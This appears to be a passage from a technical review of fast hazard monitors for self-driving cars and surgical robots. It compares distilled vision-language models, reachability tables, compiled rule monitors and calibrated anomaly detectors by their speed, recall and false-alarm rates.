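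### From flagged frames to alarms

To measure false alarms in ordinary driving, the researchers ran LSRE for 30 minutes of simulated traffic with no hazard. It flagged 8.29% of the frames without the two thresholds and 0.98% with them. A rate below 1% sounds low, but the monitor judges 36,000 frames an hour:

36,000 × 0.0098 ≈ 350 flagged frames per hour

There are fewer separate alarms than flagged frames, because flagged frames come in runs. The two thresholds lengthen these runs, since an "unsafe" verdict stands until the score has clearly recovered. There would be about 35 alarms an hour if a typical run lasted one second, and about seven if it lasted five. The paper reports neither the number of alarms nor their length. The roughly 176 flagged frames in the half-hour test could be one 18-second alarm or 176 very short ones, which would be very different for a passenger.

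Even seven false alarms an hour would be a lot for a car that brakes at each one. If the car met one real hazard of these three kinds in ten hours of driving and the monitor caught it, about 70 of the 71 alarms would be false. The same monitor might be acceptable as the trigger for a slower model that checks the scene, provided the car only slows gently while it waits.

The 94.4% recall comes from the frame-by-frame test, which was meant to show the classifier without temporal smoothing, so it should be read with the 8.29% rate of false flags rather than the 0.98%. Smoothing removes nearly nine tenths of the false flags but may well remove some correct ones too, and the paper does not give recall after smoothing.

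### How much of the speed comes from dropping the text

LSRE is fast because it is small and because it outputs a number instead of generating a text answer as the VLM does. Other distilled models make it possible to separate the two effects.

Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, used a VLM's judgements to train a second kind of driving monitor, which detects oddities such as traffic lights on the back of a truck. Their teacher, a procedure called SAVANT, prompts Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather in four separate queries, then uses a fifth to determine whether the scene is anomalous. They ran it on 9,640 real driving images, and two people reviewed and corrected about 5,000 of the results. The student, an open VLM with seven billion parameters, learned to classify a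 scene as normal or anomalous directly from the image.

The student, a seven-billion-parameter model, took 0.08 seconds per image, compared with 17.8 seconds for the teacher. Before training, the student took 1.74 seconds per image and wrote about 105 tokens per answer. After training, it wrote two tokens per answer and was about 20 times faster, with the same number of parameters.

The student was also more accurate than its teacher (94% against 88%), with similar recall (91% and 90%). Because the test set had equal numbers of normal and anomalous images, these figures mean the student wrongly flagged about 3% of the normal images and the teacher about 14%. A student that only copied its teacher should not be able to do this, so the likely reason is the human corrections, which makes the monitor partly a product of distillation and partly of ordinary labelling. The test used single still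 images, so it cannot show how soon the monitor would detect an anomaly on the road. The paper does not name the hardware used for the 0.08-second result. By the memory estimate for large models, a 16-bit model of this size would take about 0.1 seconds to generate two tokens on Thor, not counting the time to read the image.

In surgery, He, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *SurgPace*, instead shrank the model and kept its text output. The teacher, EndoChat, has 13 billion parameters and answers questions about robotic surgery images. The student has three billion and was trained on the teacher's probabilities, logits and internal representations, starting with scenes the teacher found easy. The student needs a quarter of the teacher's memory, but it still took 1.11 seconds to generate a 64-token answer on a data-centre card, compared with 1.55 seconds for the teacher.

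The student has only a quarter of the teacher's weights to read, so it should have saved more time than it did. The GPU reads about 2,000 gigabytes per second from memory, so reading the student's 6.5 gigabytes should take only about 3 milliseconds per token. The measured time was 16.5 milliseconds per token, so most of it must be overhead that does not shrink with the model.

| Model | Size | Output | Time per answer |
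|---|---|---|---|
| SurgPace | 13 → 3 billion parameters | 64 tokens before and after | 1.55 → 1.11 s |
| SAVANT's student, before and after training | 7 billion before and after | 105 → 2 tokens | 1.74 → 0.08 s |

The first step in turning such a model into a monitor is therefore to remove text generation. SurgPace's student model was designed to assist surgeons, not to raise alarms. It takes 1.1 seconds to respond, so it could warn that a surgeon is about to clip the wrong duct, but not that an instrument is a millimetre from tissue. It can also describe things that the image doesn't clearly show, which would be dangerous in a monitor. In one test case, the image was too unclear to confirm any object, according to the reference description, but the student described a knife cutting upwards through a flap of tissue.

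### Distilling a driver

Driving models have also been distilled, with large speedups. *RT-VLA* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) distils SimLingo, the driving model that collided on most of its routes when it had to answer within 500 milliseconds. The student learns to copy the teacher's internal features, its planned path and the softened probabilities of its words. A final on-policy step corrects the commentary that the student writes itself. On a data-centre card, the teacher took 1,544 milliseconds per frame, while the student took 196 with its commentary (7.9 times faster) and 34 without (44.8 times faster).

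Most of the larger figure comes from leaving out the language output, not from distillation. SimLingo-BASE, an undistilled model of the same family with no language output, takes 41 milliseconds. This accounts for a factor of about 38, and the distilled student is only a fifth faster than SimLingo-BASE.

Distillation greatly improved the student's driving. The same small network scored 34 out of 100 on simulated routes when trained without the teacher and 85 when trained with it, matching SimLingo. Delay evidently has little effect on these scores, since a teacher that needs 1.5 seconds per frame also reached 85. The student's language component is used only after a drive, so it adds no delay on the road. If something goes wrong, the developers can feed it the recorded frames and get a commentary on the car's intended actions.

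This does not show that a monitor can be distilled just as well. A driving model can learn from every frame of ordinary driving, because there is always a path to copy. A monitor learns most from hazards, which are rare, so it gains very little from a teacher's labels on a million uneventful frames. A driving model that steers slightly wrong can also correct itself at the next frame, whereas a monitor that mistakes a stopped school bus for a parked one may repeat the error in every frame until the car has passed. Monitors are needed for such cases, and a driving model's average score is little evidence of how well a distilled monitor would handle them.

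Huang, Hua and colleagues acknowledge that their student model inherits the teacher's systematic errors. If a company distilled both its driving model and its monitor from one large model, both could inherit the same errors, and the monitor would then approve the mistakes it was meant to catch. LSRE largely avoids this problem because its teacher is a general VLM that plays no part in driving the car.

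### A collision monitor from a dashcam company

Nexar, which collects dashcam video, has published the most practical figures, which come from the kind of computer a car might carry. Its monitor, BADAS-2.0, predicts whether the filming car is about to be in a collision. *Beyond the Beep* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher with 300 million parameters that processes two seconds of video at a time and was trained on 178,500 human-labelled videos. Nexar distilled it into two students. The loss gives a weight of 0.6 to the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 4, 0.3 to the human labels and 0.1 to internal features. For the last quarter of training, the students train on the human labels alone.

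| Model | Parameters | Time on Jetson Thor | Events flagged in advance (recall) | Safe clips flagged (false-alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 300 million | 41 ms | 91.3% | 4.6% |
| Larger student | 86 million | 12.5 ms | 89.9% | 9.7% |
| Smaller student | 22 million | 5.9 ms | 85.5% | 12.2% |

The recall figures come from 888 clips of rare situations and the false-alarm rates from a separate set of 1,344 clips. Both get worse as the model shrinks. The abstract's claim of near-parity in accuracy holds for average precision, which measures how well a model ranks dangerous clips above safe ones. The teacher scores 0.940 and the students 0.941 and 0.933. But a monitor has to work at one fixed threshold, where the students raise two to three times as many false alarms as the teacher. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more events.

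The loss of recall is largest where the task is hardest. For animals on the road, the teacher flagged 79% of events in advance and the smaller student flagged 67%. The student's warnings still came earlier on average, 1.46 seconds ahead compared with 1.31, so comparing lead times alone would favor the worst of the three monitors. Goldshmidt and colleagues explain that the student catches only the clear cases, which tend to develop slowly, and misses the late ones that lower the teacher's average.

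Nexar also ran the test missing from LSRE by training the smaller student in stages. When trained from a random start on human labels alone, the student wrongly flagged 35.5% of the safe clips among the rare situations. Pretraining it to predict hidden parts of the picture in 2.25 million unlabelled dashcam videos cut that rate to 20.6%, and adding the teacher cut it to 9.1%. Distillation more than halved the remaining false alarms, but most of the improvement in ranking came from the unlabelled video.

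Distillation wasn't necessary to meet the deadline. Nexar allows 125 milliseconds per prediction, the time between two frames at eight frames a second, and the undistilled teacher takes 41 on Thor. An earlier version with the same number of parameters took 2.5 seconds on a data-centre card, almost all of it spent preparing the video, and better software cut that to 34 milliseconds. A company with a Thor to spare would do better to run the teacher, but the students would be useful on a cheaper chip or one that is busy with other work.

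The teacher here is a video model rather than a VLM, which seems to be the right choice for collisions. Goldshmidt and colleagues also trained a two-billion-parameter VLM on their data. On the rare situations, it reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.82, compared with 0.93 for the 22-million-parameter student. Predicting a collision depends mostly on how things move, as detecting the slipping needle did. The stopped school bus is instead a semantic hazard, and none of the ten groups in Nexar's test covers it.

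## Predictors prepared in advance without a large teacher

A monitor can be fast without learning anything from a large model. Ferrando lists "offline predictors" alongside distilled models but doesn't describe them. Engineers can calculate in advance which situations no action can make safe, turn safety rules into a small program, or train a model on normal operation and measure how far the current run departs from it. In surgery, nearly all the evidence on fast monitors comes from predictors prepared without a large teacher.

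### Tables of states that are too late to save

A reachability table covers every combination of positions and speeds that the machine might be in. For each one, it stores how close the machine will come to harm if it responds as well as it can. For the pallet in the road, two numbers describe the state: the distance d and the speed v. If the car can only brake, at a deceleration a of 5 m/s², each entry is the distance left over once it has stopped:

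V = d − v²/2a

| Distance to the pallet | V at 50 km/h | V at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.7 m | −57.2 m |
| 40 m | 20.7 m | −37.2 m |
| 90 m | 70.7 m | 12.8 m |

A negative entry means the car will hit the pallet even if it brakes immediately. The monitor looks up the current entry and must raise the alarm before V drops below the distance the car covers during the monitor's delay and while the brakes build up force.

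The pallet doesn't really need a table, because the formula is quick enough. A table becomes useful when the obstacle moves too, as when another car cuts in. The software first fills every entry with the current gap g, then recalculates all of them until the values stop changing:

new V(x) = min( g(x), max over u of min over w of V(next state) )

Here x is the state, u is anything the car might do next and w is anything the other driver might do. The result is the smallest gap that will occur if the car always makes its best move and the other driver always makes the worst one. This calculation may run for hours, but it finishes before the trip. On the road, the car only looks up the result, which takes microseconds and about the same time for every state. Engineers can therefore bound the worst-case lookup time far more easily than a language model's worst-case response time.

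The table grows quickly with the number of variables. At 100 steps per variable, two variables need 10,000 entries and six need a trillion. On the Raven II robot, the three joints that position an instrument have six variables, a position and a speed for each joint, and all seven joints have 14. A neural network can approximate a table that is too large to store, but the guarantee then no longer follows from the calculation. The table also can't account for anything outside its variables, such as the stop arm of a school bus. In surgery, the variables would have to include the position of soft tissue, which shifts whenever an instrument touches it.

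### Rules compiled into monitors

Engineers can write a traffic rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and a program then compiles the formula into a small state machine. For example, the rule "once a school bus ahead has put out its stop arm, the car must not pass until the arm folds in" becomes a machine with three states: free, hold and violated. The machine moves from free to hold when the car's camera software reports a bus with its arm out, and back when the software reports that the arm has folded in. If the car passes during a hold, the state becomes violated and the monitor raises the alarm. Each step is one lookup in a table with a few dozen entries, which takes far less than a millisecond.

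A compiled rule can still fail if its inputs are wrong. In Austin, a rule that relied on the remote assistant's wrong answer would have stayed in the free state and let the car pass. Compiling a rule moves the reasoning offline, but the system must still recognize objects at run time. In *AutoAgent0*, the rule check takes 12 milliseconds and the object detector takes 304. A rule monitor also can't catch a danger that nobody wrote a rule for.

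A large language model can help to write the rules, since that work has no deadline. Ferrando describes research by Cohen and Peled in which a language model turns plain English into a monitor through repeated prompting and checking. People still have to vet the result. A model might draft the rule as "whenever the arm is out, the car is stationary". A car that detects the bus from far away would immediately break this rule, even though it has several seconds before it must start to brake. Running the draft on a few recorded drives would expose the mistake. Ferrando wants language models to propose rules but insists that formal methods produce and enforce the monitor. An engineer can read and correct a rule before the car goes on the road, but can hardly do the same with the weights of a distilled network.

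Ferrando also points to predictive monitors, which use a model of the system to report a violation before it happens. If the bus's stop arm comes out when the car is already too close to stop, such a monitor could raise the alarm before the car reaches the bus. It would need something like a reachability table to determine that the car can't stop in time.

### Models of normal behaviour

Many surgical failures cannot be described by a short list of variables or a rule. A grip on tissue, for example, can go wrong in dozens of ways, and nobody can list them all. A model of normal behaviour does not need such a list, because developers train it only on successful runs. At run time, it scores each moment by how far the run departs from what it learned. AESOP's store of scene descriptions is a simple version of such a model. The monitor does one fixed-size calculation per moment and compares the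 score with a threshold.

Such a monitor detects novelty, not danger, so its score may rise because of a harmless new camera angle and stay low when a dangerous action looks like an ordinary one. The score also doesn't indicate the type of hazard. A robot that should hold still after one kind of failure and release the tissue after another therefore needs another check to choose between them.

### Setting the threshold from 19 successful runs

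Developers could set the threshold by trial and error, but they would need examples of failures to do it well. Conformal calibration needs only successful runs. The monitor scores N successful runs that it has not trained on, and the software notes the highest score in each. It sorts these peaks from lowest to highest and uses the one at this rank as the threshold:

rank = (N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

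Here α is the share of successful runs in which the developers will tolerate a false alarm. Huang and colleagues used 19 runs for each surgical task and an α of 5%. The rank is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 peaks. If the peaks ranged from 31 to 58, the monitor would raise an alarm at any score above 58.

If the next successful run is comparable to the 19, meaning that the order of the 20 runs carries no information, then each run is equally likely to have the highest peak. The chance that the new run exceeds all the others is therefore 1 in 20, or 5%, regardless of what the scores mean or how bad the model is.

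With 19 runs, 5% is also the lowest target available. A target of 1% requires 99 successful runs, and 0.1% requires 999. Low targets matter because the guarantee applies to one run of one task. If an operation consisted of 30 such tasks and false alarms were independent, false alarms at a 5% rate would interrupt 79% of operations at least once. AESOP's 5% is looser still because it applies to single images.

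The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that a team might have collected. About one set in seven gives a threshold that more than 10% of later successful runs will exceed. The guarantee no longer holds if later runs aren't comparable to the original 19, for instance because the hospital changes the camera or the next patient's tissue looks different.

Scores can drift during a normal run, so some monitors use a threshold that changes with time. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at each time step to the average score of successful runs at that step plus a calibrated margin. When Huang and colleagues tried such thresholds, false alarms fell from two in 80 runs to none, but the share of failures detected fell from 95.6% to 87.5%.

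Calibration does not show how many failures a monitor misses. A monitor whose score never changed would satisfy the guarantee but never detect anything. To measure recall, developers need examples of failures, which they have to find or stage themselves.

### What a reaction time of 57 milliseconds means

*Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, from 2020, describes an early monitor of this small, fast type, though training it required labelled errors. The monitor first recognises the surgeon's current gesture, such as pushing the needle through the tissue, from the instruments' movements. It then runs a small network trained on errors in that gesture. Some were human errors from 39 recordings of suturing on practice material, in which the researchers had marked 144 of 793 gestures as faulty. The others came from faults they injected into a simulated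 Raven II while it moved blocks.

The monitor reached an F1 score of 0.88 for the injected faults and 0.76 for the human errors. Without the gesture step, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72, so identifying the surgeon's gesture helped, mainly with the faults.

On average, the alarms came 1,693 milliseconds after faults and 57 milliseconds after human errors. The abstract calls these figures "reaction time" windows, which sounds like time left to act, but the paper defines reaction time as the moment of the error minus the moment of detection, and both averages in the results are negative.

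The researchers also labelled a whole gesture as faulty even if the mistake came near its end, and measured reaction time from the start of the gesture. An alarm that counts as late may therefore still come before the mistake itself, such as dropping the needle. The alarm came before the gesture began for about 44% of the faulty suturing gestures and 28% of the faulty block-moving gestures.

Timing varied widely around these averages, with standard deviations of about 1 second for suturing and 5.7 seconds for the blocks. The figure of 57 milliseconds also looks too favourable, because the paper lists separate averages for eight suturing gestures with errors, and seven of them are later than that, by up to 2.6 seconds for pushing the needle through the tissue. Computation added little delay, taking 2.1 milliseconds per sample for suturing and 3.2 for the blocks. The gesture step added more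 because the monitor had to see enough of a gesture to recognise it. A version without that step raised its suturing alarms 221 milliseconds early on average, but made more mistakes.

### Six years later

The same group's 2026 detector uses video as well as movement data. Roodabeh and colleagues process the frames with an image network pretrained on ordinary photographs and combine its output with a fixed set of sentences of the form "a surgeon is [gesture] but [error]". Because the sentences never change, a text encoder can turn them into numbers before the operation. During surgery, a small network relates the frames to the sentences and estimates the probability of an error in each two-second window.

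On 67 practice recordings of suturing and needle passing, the image network alone reached an F1 score of 0.719. Adding the sentences raised this to 0.745, and adding the movement data raised it to 0.760, the best result. These gains are small compared with the variation between test splits, which was about 0.045. The 2020 monitor scored 0.76 for suturing in the same collection, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the monitors used different windows and labels.

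Roodabeh and colleagues also tested the method on 48 videos of suturing in real operations, which is rarer and more valuable evidence. The F1 score was 0.746 and the accuracy 62.3%. Both figures can be right only if at least 55% of the test windows contained an error, but the paper reports a share of about 40% for the whole collection. With 55% errors, a monitor that flagged every window would have an F1 score of about 0.71. The method may therefore be barely better than a constant alarm on real surgery, but we can't tell without recall and false-alarm rates.

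### Handing over when five models disagree

A monitor can also use an autonomous robot's uncertainty about what to do next. In *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025) trained five copies of a model that controls a robot as it pulls tissue into a desired shape. The copies were trained on the same simulated data but started from different random weights. At each step, every copy outputs a movement, and the robot carries out the average.

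The change in disagreement after the first movement predicted failure much better than the amount of disagreement, which was a poor sign. In successful trials, the five proposals converged quickly, while in failing trials they converged less or not at all. The researchers set thresholds on this change using 30 trials that included failures. If the disagreement does not shrink enough, a person takes over the arm and finishes the task.

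In 40 trials on pieces of chicken and beef, the robot would have failed 21 times without help. Using disagreement about position, the monitor missed 2 of the 21 failures (9.5%) and triggered unnecessary requests for help in 4 of the other 19 trials (21.1%). Adding disagreement about rotation reduced the misses to 1 but raised the unnecessary requests to 9. The paper reports that success rose from 47.5% to 95%, but a person completed 23 of the 40 tasks.

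The alarm comes after one small movement, when the tissue has hardly moved, so a surgeon who takes over within a second or two is fast enough. The paper gives no computing times. Its thresholds for chicken also worked on beef without adjustment, but they did not work on a two-arm task, where the position threshold triggered requests for help in seven of ten trials and only one needed it.

Models can agree and still be wrong. When Huang and colleagues adapted the method to their own surgical tasks, with three models instead of five, it detected 32.2% of failures. It missed all 20 slipping needles and all 20 needle pickups with blood on the camera.

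### A monitor trained only on success

Huang and colleagues' own monitor, FoMo-FD, is the most thoroughly tested surgical predictor of this kind. It learns how the image should change when the robot carries out a given command. For each task, it was trained on 100 or 250 successful demonstrations by one operator.

1. A pretrained image network turns each camera frame into numbers, and a second network compresses them.
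2. The monitor takes four consecutive frames and the next four commands, and looks at the frame that follows those commands.
3. A network has learned a reversible path from random noise to the frames that normally occur at this point. The software runs the observed frame backwards along this path.
4. A frame that fits the commands ends up at about the usual distance from the centre of the noise. A frame that does not fit ends up further out, and the squared distance is the score.

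Two of the four test tasks, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, were done in simulation. The other two, pulling back tissue and inserting a small tube called a shunt, were done on a real robot with artificial tissue. The 320 failed runs included twenty kinds of failure, from dropped needles to a frozen camera.

| Monitor | Camera | Failures detected (recall) | Successful runs flagged (false-alarm rate) |
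|---|---|---|---|
| FoMo-FD | wrist | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| FoMo-FD without the commands | wrist | 83.4% | 3.8% |
| FoMo-FD | fixed | 46.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no training on the tasks | wrist | 17.8% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no training on the tasks | fixed | 20.3% | 12.5% |

The VLM flagged successful runs almost as often as failed ones, so its alarms were nearly useless. It received only one frame per second, had no calibrated threshold, and, at eight billion parameters, is far from the strongest model of 2026. Still, the comparison shows that a general model small enough to run on a robot does not recognise these failures without training.

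The wrist-camera result also makes FoMo-FD look somewhat better than it is. Averaged over four training runs with different random starts, it detected 93.4% of failures and flagged 4.7% of successful runs. But Huang and colleagues caused 230 of the 320 failures on purpose, for instance by opening the gripper or adding a second needle. The monitor missed only three of these, but it missed 11 of the 90 failures that the robot produced by itself, a recall of 87.8% for natural failures.

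The fixed camera results show that calibration does not ensure that a monitor will detect most failures. The threshold came from the same procedure and raised no false alarms in 80 successful runs, but the monitor missed more than half of the failures. It detected none of the 40 insecure grips on a needle or ring because the decisive movement near the instrument tip is tiny in the wider picture. With the wrist camera, it detected 38 of them. When the task was pulling back tissue, where the whole scene changes, the monitor detected all 40 failures with the fixed camera. Another score from the same trained network, based on how much its predictions varied, detected only 5 of 320 failures from the fixed camera, with one false alarm. In an operation the picture usually comes from an endoscope, and nobody has tested FoMo-FD with one.

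### Where the second goes

FoMo-FD's alarms from the wrist camera came 0.98 seconds after the onset of the failure on average. Huang and colleagues measured this by replaying the recordings at their original speed, with computing time included. The delay depends strongly on what goes wrong:

| Failure | Mean delay |
|---|---|
| Blood covers the camera | 0.07 s |
| Tissue slips out of the gripper | 0.07 s |
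| Robot drops the ring | 0.32 s |
| Robot drops the needle | 0.44 s |
| Robot lines up the shunt wrongly | 1.58 s |
| Insecure grip on the needle | 1.77 s |
| Robot lines up the ring wrongly | 2.33 s |
| Needle starts in an unfamiliar place | 3.44 s |

The software does the same calculation for every kind of failure, so computing can't take much more than the 0.07 seconds of the fastest alarms. At least 0.9 of the 0.98 seconds is therefore spent waiting, partly for the next frame but mostly for visible evidence of the failure. Blood on the lens changes the whole picture at once, but an insecure grip looks almost like a good one until the needle starts to tilt. A faster computer would not shorten the wait for that evidence.

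Speed matters much more for some failures than for others. If the calculation took half a second, as the VLM in Runwal and colleagues' road observer does, the average delay would rise from about 1 second to about 1.4, but the delay for slipping tissue would rise about sevenfold, from 0.07 to about 0.5 seconds. Even 0.07 seconds is too long when an instrument is 1 millimetre from soft tissue and moving at 20 millimetres per second, which allows only 0.024 seconds.

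Developers can shorten the delay a little by using fewer earlier frames. On 145 failures that every tested version caught, the mean delay was 0.63 seconds with one earlier frame, 0.72 with the standard four, and 0.84 with eight.

### Faster checks on other robots

Results from general robot monitors published in 2026 confirm that small predictors are quick, and some of these monitors are designed to shorten the wait for evidence. *RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains on successful runs, as FoMo-FD does, but follows the outlines of objects instead of whole images. It compares the objects' motion with the robot's position and assigned task.

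RC-NF was tested on simulated household tasks against GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5, which judged the scene once a second. The measure was the chance that a monitor scores an abnormal moment higher than a normal one, where 50% is guessing. RC-NF averaged 93%, and GPT-5, the best of the three large models, averaged 85%. The gap was widest when the robot moved a book towards the wrong compartment of a desk organiser. RC-NF reached 97% on that task, while the large models scored between 49% and 53%. Newer large models would probably do better. RC-NF, a small model, could detect this seemingly semantic hazard because it had trained on 50 demonstrations of where the book belongs. It would have no basis for judging a compartment in a task it had not trained on.

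RC-NF partly relies on a large model. In the physical tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro drew a box around the object in the first frame, and a segmentation model tracked the object from there. The large model's delay comes before the movement starts, so it does not slow the monitoring.

Other monitors also train on failed runs. Park and colleagues use a small network to compute a failure score from internal values that the robot's control model already produces. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to recognise failure in the current image and another to predict what the image will show after the robot's next actions.

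| Monitor | Time per check | Graphics card | Needs failed runs for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 1 ms | RTX A6000 | Yes |
| ReAP, current image only | 9.7 ms | A800 | Yes |
| ReAP, predicted image | 81 ms, including 67 ms for the robot's control model | A800 | Yes |
| RC-NF | under 100 ms | RTX 3090 | No |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, tested by Park and colleagues | 2,343 ms | RTX A6000 | No |

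In Park and colleagues' test, the small network was also more accurate than the VLM, with a balanced accuracy of 84% compared with 71%. The 1 millisecond probably excludes the time needed to run the control model, whose values the monitor needs as input.

ReAP's prediction shortens the wait for an alarm because it assesses an action before the robot carries it out. In one set of simulated tasks, the network that uses only the current image raised its alarm 45% of the way through a failed run on average, counting a missed failure as 100%. Adding the prediction network lowered the average to 33% and required about 14 milliseconds of extra computing per check. The earlier alarms gained far more time than speeding up a 10-millisecond calculation could. Balanced accuracy also rose slightly, from 74% to 77%.

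Failed runs are expensive to collect and label, but the number of labelled runs affects how well a monitor performs. In *RoboMonitor*, Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter monitor first on 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings and then on runs that people had labelled. Its average precision for failures was 46% with 52 labelled runs and 72% with 100. Training only on successful runs is appealing in surgery because each labelled failure may involve an injured patient.

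### No distilled monitor for surgery

There appears to be no published surgical monitor distilled from a large model. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Roodabeh and colleagues name one in their reviews of earlier work, and SurgPace, the distilled surgical model, answers questions rather than raising alarms. The closest example is in Roodabeh and colleagues' method. They had no list of typical errors for the gestures in the videos of real operations, so they asked ChatGPT to match errors to gestures and used its answers in the sentences for their detector. A large model thus supplied some surgical knowledge in advance, much as one might be used to draft a rule for a car.

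One likely reason is the lack of a good teacher. A student distilled from a VLM that flags 17.8% of failed runs and 16.2% of successful ones would learn almost nothing about slips and bad grips. Roodabeh and colleagues point to research in which VLMs did relatively poorly at finding surgical errors alone but became competitive when given expert knowledge about the procedure. A teacher of that kind might be worth distilling, particularly for errors of judgement. A surgeon about to clip the wrong duct may move the instrument exactly as in a successful operation, with a secure grip and a clear image, so a monitor that has only learned what normal movement looks like would not raise an alarm.

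## What a small monitor may miss, and what would show it is safe enough

The fourth premise is that a small predictor still detects enough hazards without too many false alarms. This is much harder to test than speed. An engineer can time a thousand predictions in under two minutes at ten per second, but collecting a thousand real hazards may take years. Most published tests use a few hundred hazards of the same kinds as those in the training data, so they don't show how a monitor handles hazards its developers never thought of.

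### Hazards missing from the training data

A large VLM has learned from text and images about almost everything that happens on a road, while a student learns only from the scenes its developers choose. *LSRE* mentions obeying a traffic officer's gestures as a rule that is obvious to people but hard to program, and it is not among the three rules its student learned. If an officer waves the car to a stop at a green light, the student has not been trained to treat driving on as unsafe. Developers can add more rules, but only ones they have thought of. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) describes real robot failures as subtle, combinatorial and difficult to enumerate.

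A distilled model can still be a useful monitor without covering every hazard, and such models often work well on new examples of familiar hazards. LSRE flagged 87% of unsafe frames even in settings for which it had only ten training clips.

The most careful comparison comes from software that screens text for harmful requests. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard 3, a safety model with eight billion parameters, to label about 97,000 prompts, then trained several small student models on those labels. They tested all the models on 5,761 harmful prompts, nearly all from collections kept out of training, and 600 harmless ones.

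| Model | Parameters | Harmful prompts flagged (recall) | Harmless prompts flagged (false-alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% |
| Student that writes its verdict | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% |
| Student that only classifies | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% |

The half-billion-parameter student nearly matched its teacher. The smallest of the three models caught the most harmful prompts but raised twice as many false alarms as the teacher, so it may have been more likely to flag any prompt, harmful or not. The prompts were new to the students but came from seven familiar categories of harm, so the result is encouraging for new wordings of a known danger but doesn't show how the students would handle a new kind of danger. All three models, including the teacher, missed roughly a quarter of the harmful prompts.

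Rare hazards need extra weight in training. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues weighted scarce categories more heavily, and when they removed that weighting, the recall of an even smaller student fell from 48.7% to 26.0%. About a third of their training prompts were harmful. Hazards make up a far smaller share of recorded driving, so the problem is probably worse there.

For driving, Lian, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive-KD*, distilled a VLM with eight billion parameters into one with a single billion. The student also trained on 10,500 driving questions that people had answered. Another language model then graded each model's answers to questions about road scenes, out of 100:

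| Model | Perception | Reasoning | Planning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 33.3 | 21.0 | 22.4 | 25.5 |
| Student after training | 43.5 | 33.2 | 55.5 | 44.1 |
| Teacher | 40.1 | 41.2 | 32.8 | 38.0 |

The student scored higher than its teacher on average but eight points lower on reasoning, which here means working out how the things in a scene relate and what will happen next. Recognising why a stopped school bus matters depends heavily on reasoning, so the average score is a poor guide to how well the student would work as a semantic monitor. Lian and colleagues call reasoning the hardest ability to transfer and want extensive tests on rare cases before anyone puts such a student in a vehicle.

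No published driving test appears to compare a student with its teacher on a kind of hazard left out of the student's training. Such a test would be easy to run. For example, LSRE could be trained on two of its three rules and tested on the third.

### Errors copied from the teacher

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would miss every hazard that the teacher misses, and current teachers miss a lot. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in which a VLM predicts what the car should do and a second step compares this with what the car did. The comparison matters because a stopped bus, for example, is dangerous only if the car doesn't wait. On 235 generated video clips, the published rates imply that the monitor flagged 85 of 110 anomalies, a recall of 77.3%, and wrongly flagged 15 of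 125 normal clips. The semantic observer that missed its 90% target had the same recall.

Developers can correct the teacher's labels before the student trains on them. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues noticed that Llama Guard 3 often failed to flag personal data, and that it labelled as safe some prompts from two collections that contain only harmful ones. They added the missing label to 1,711 prompts and corrected or dropped about 240 others. The smaller student's recall was 48.7% with the corrections and 47.8% without them, a difference well within the noise.

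*RSKD* (2026), a method for driving VLMs, makes such corrections automatically. It gives the teacher's prediction a consistency score of zero if it contradicts the known answer on, for example, left versus right or moving versus stopped. *PlanGuard* (2026), which screens robots' plans for danger, can still train its student on such errors. For some of the hardest examples, its teacher writes a new answer without seeing the human label, and the student trains on that answer even if it disagrees with the label. Brusnicki and colleagues used software to discard labels that contradicted the teacher's own explanation. This check requires no human answer, but it can't catch a mistake that the teacher explains consistently.

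Most of these corrections require correct labels from a source other than the teacher, and teams use a teacher to avoid collecting those labels. A team with a limited labelling budget should therefore label hazards and the kinds of cases it suspects the teacher gets wrong, and use the teacher's labels for uneventful driving.

Switching to a stronger teacher may not help. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, studied classifiers trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to their input. More robust teachers often failed to make their students more robust, and some made them less robust. The damage came from training examples that the student could not learn robustly. The student memorised noise when the teacher was confident about these examples, but not when the teacher was unsure. In Lian and colleagues' tests, replacing the eight-billion-parameter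 teacher with one of 38 billion lowered the small student's reasoning score from 33 to 29, about the same as training on the human answers alone. The larger teacher was slightly worse at reasoning, so a team should at least test a candidate teacher on the skill it wants to transfer.

### Agreement with the teacher

If the teacher also labels the test set, the test measures agreement and not recall. Suppose both models see the same 1,000 real hazards:

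| | Student flags | Student misses |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher flags | 860 | 40 |
| Teacher misses | 20 | 80 |

The student catches 860 of the 900 hazards the teacher labeled, or 96%. Its true recall is 880 of all 1,000 hazards, or 88%. Scoring against the teacher's labels would also count the 20 hazards that only the student caught as false alarms.

For this reason, Da Cruz Filho and colleagues did not use their teacher model on the test prompts. *LSRE* describes its frame-by-frame test as a measure of how faithfully a model reproduces the VLM's judgements, but the VLM scored only 94% on the main clips. The labels must therefore have come from another source, and the published recall does measure correctness.

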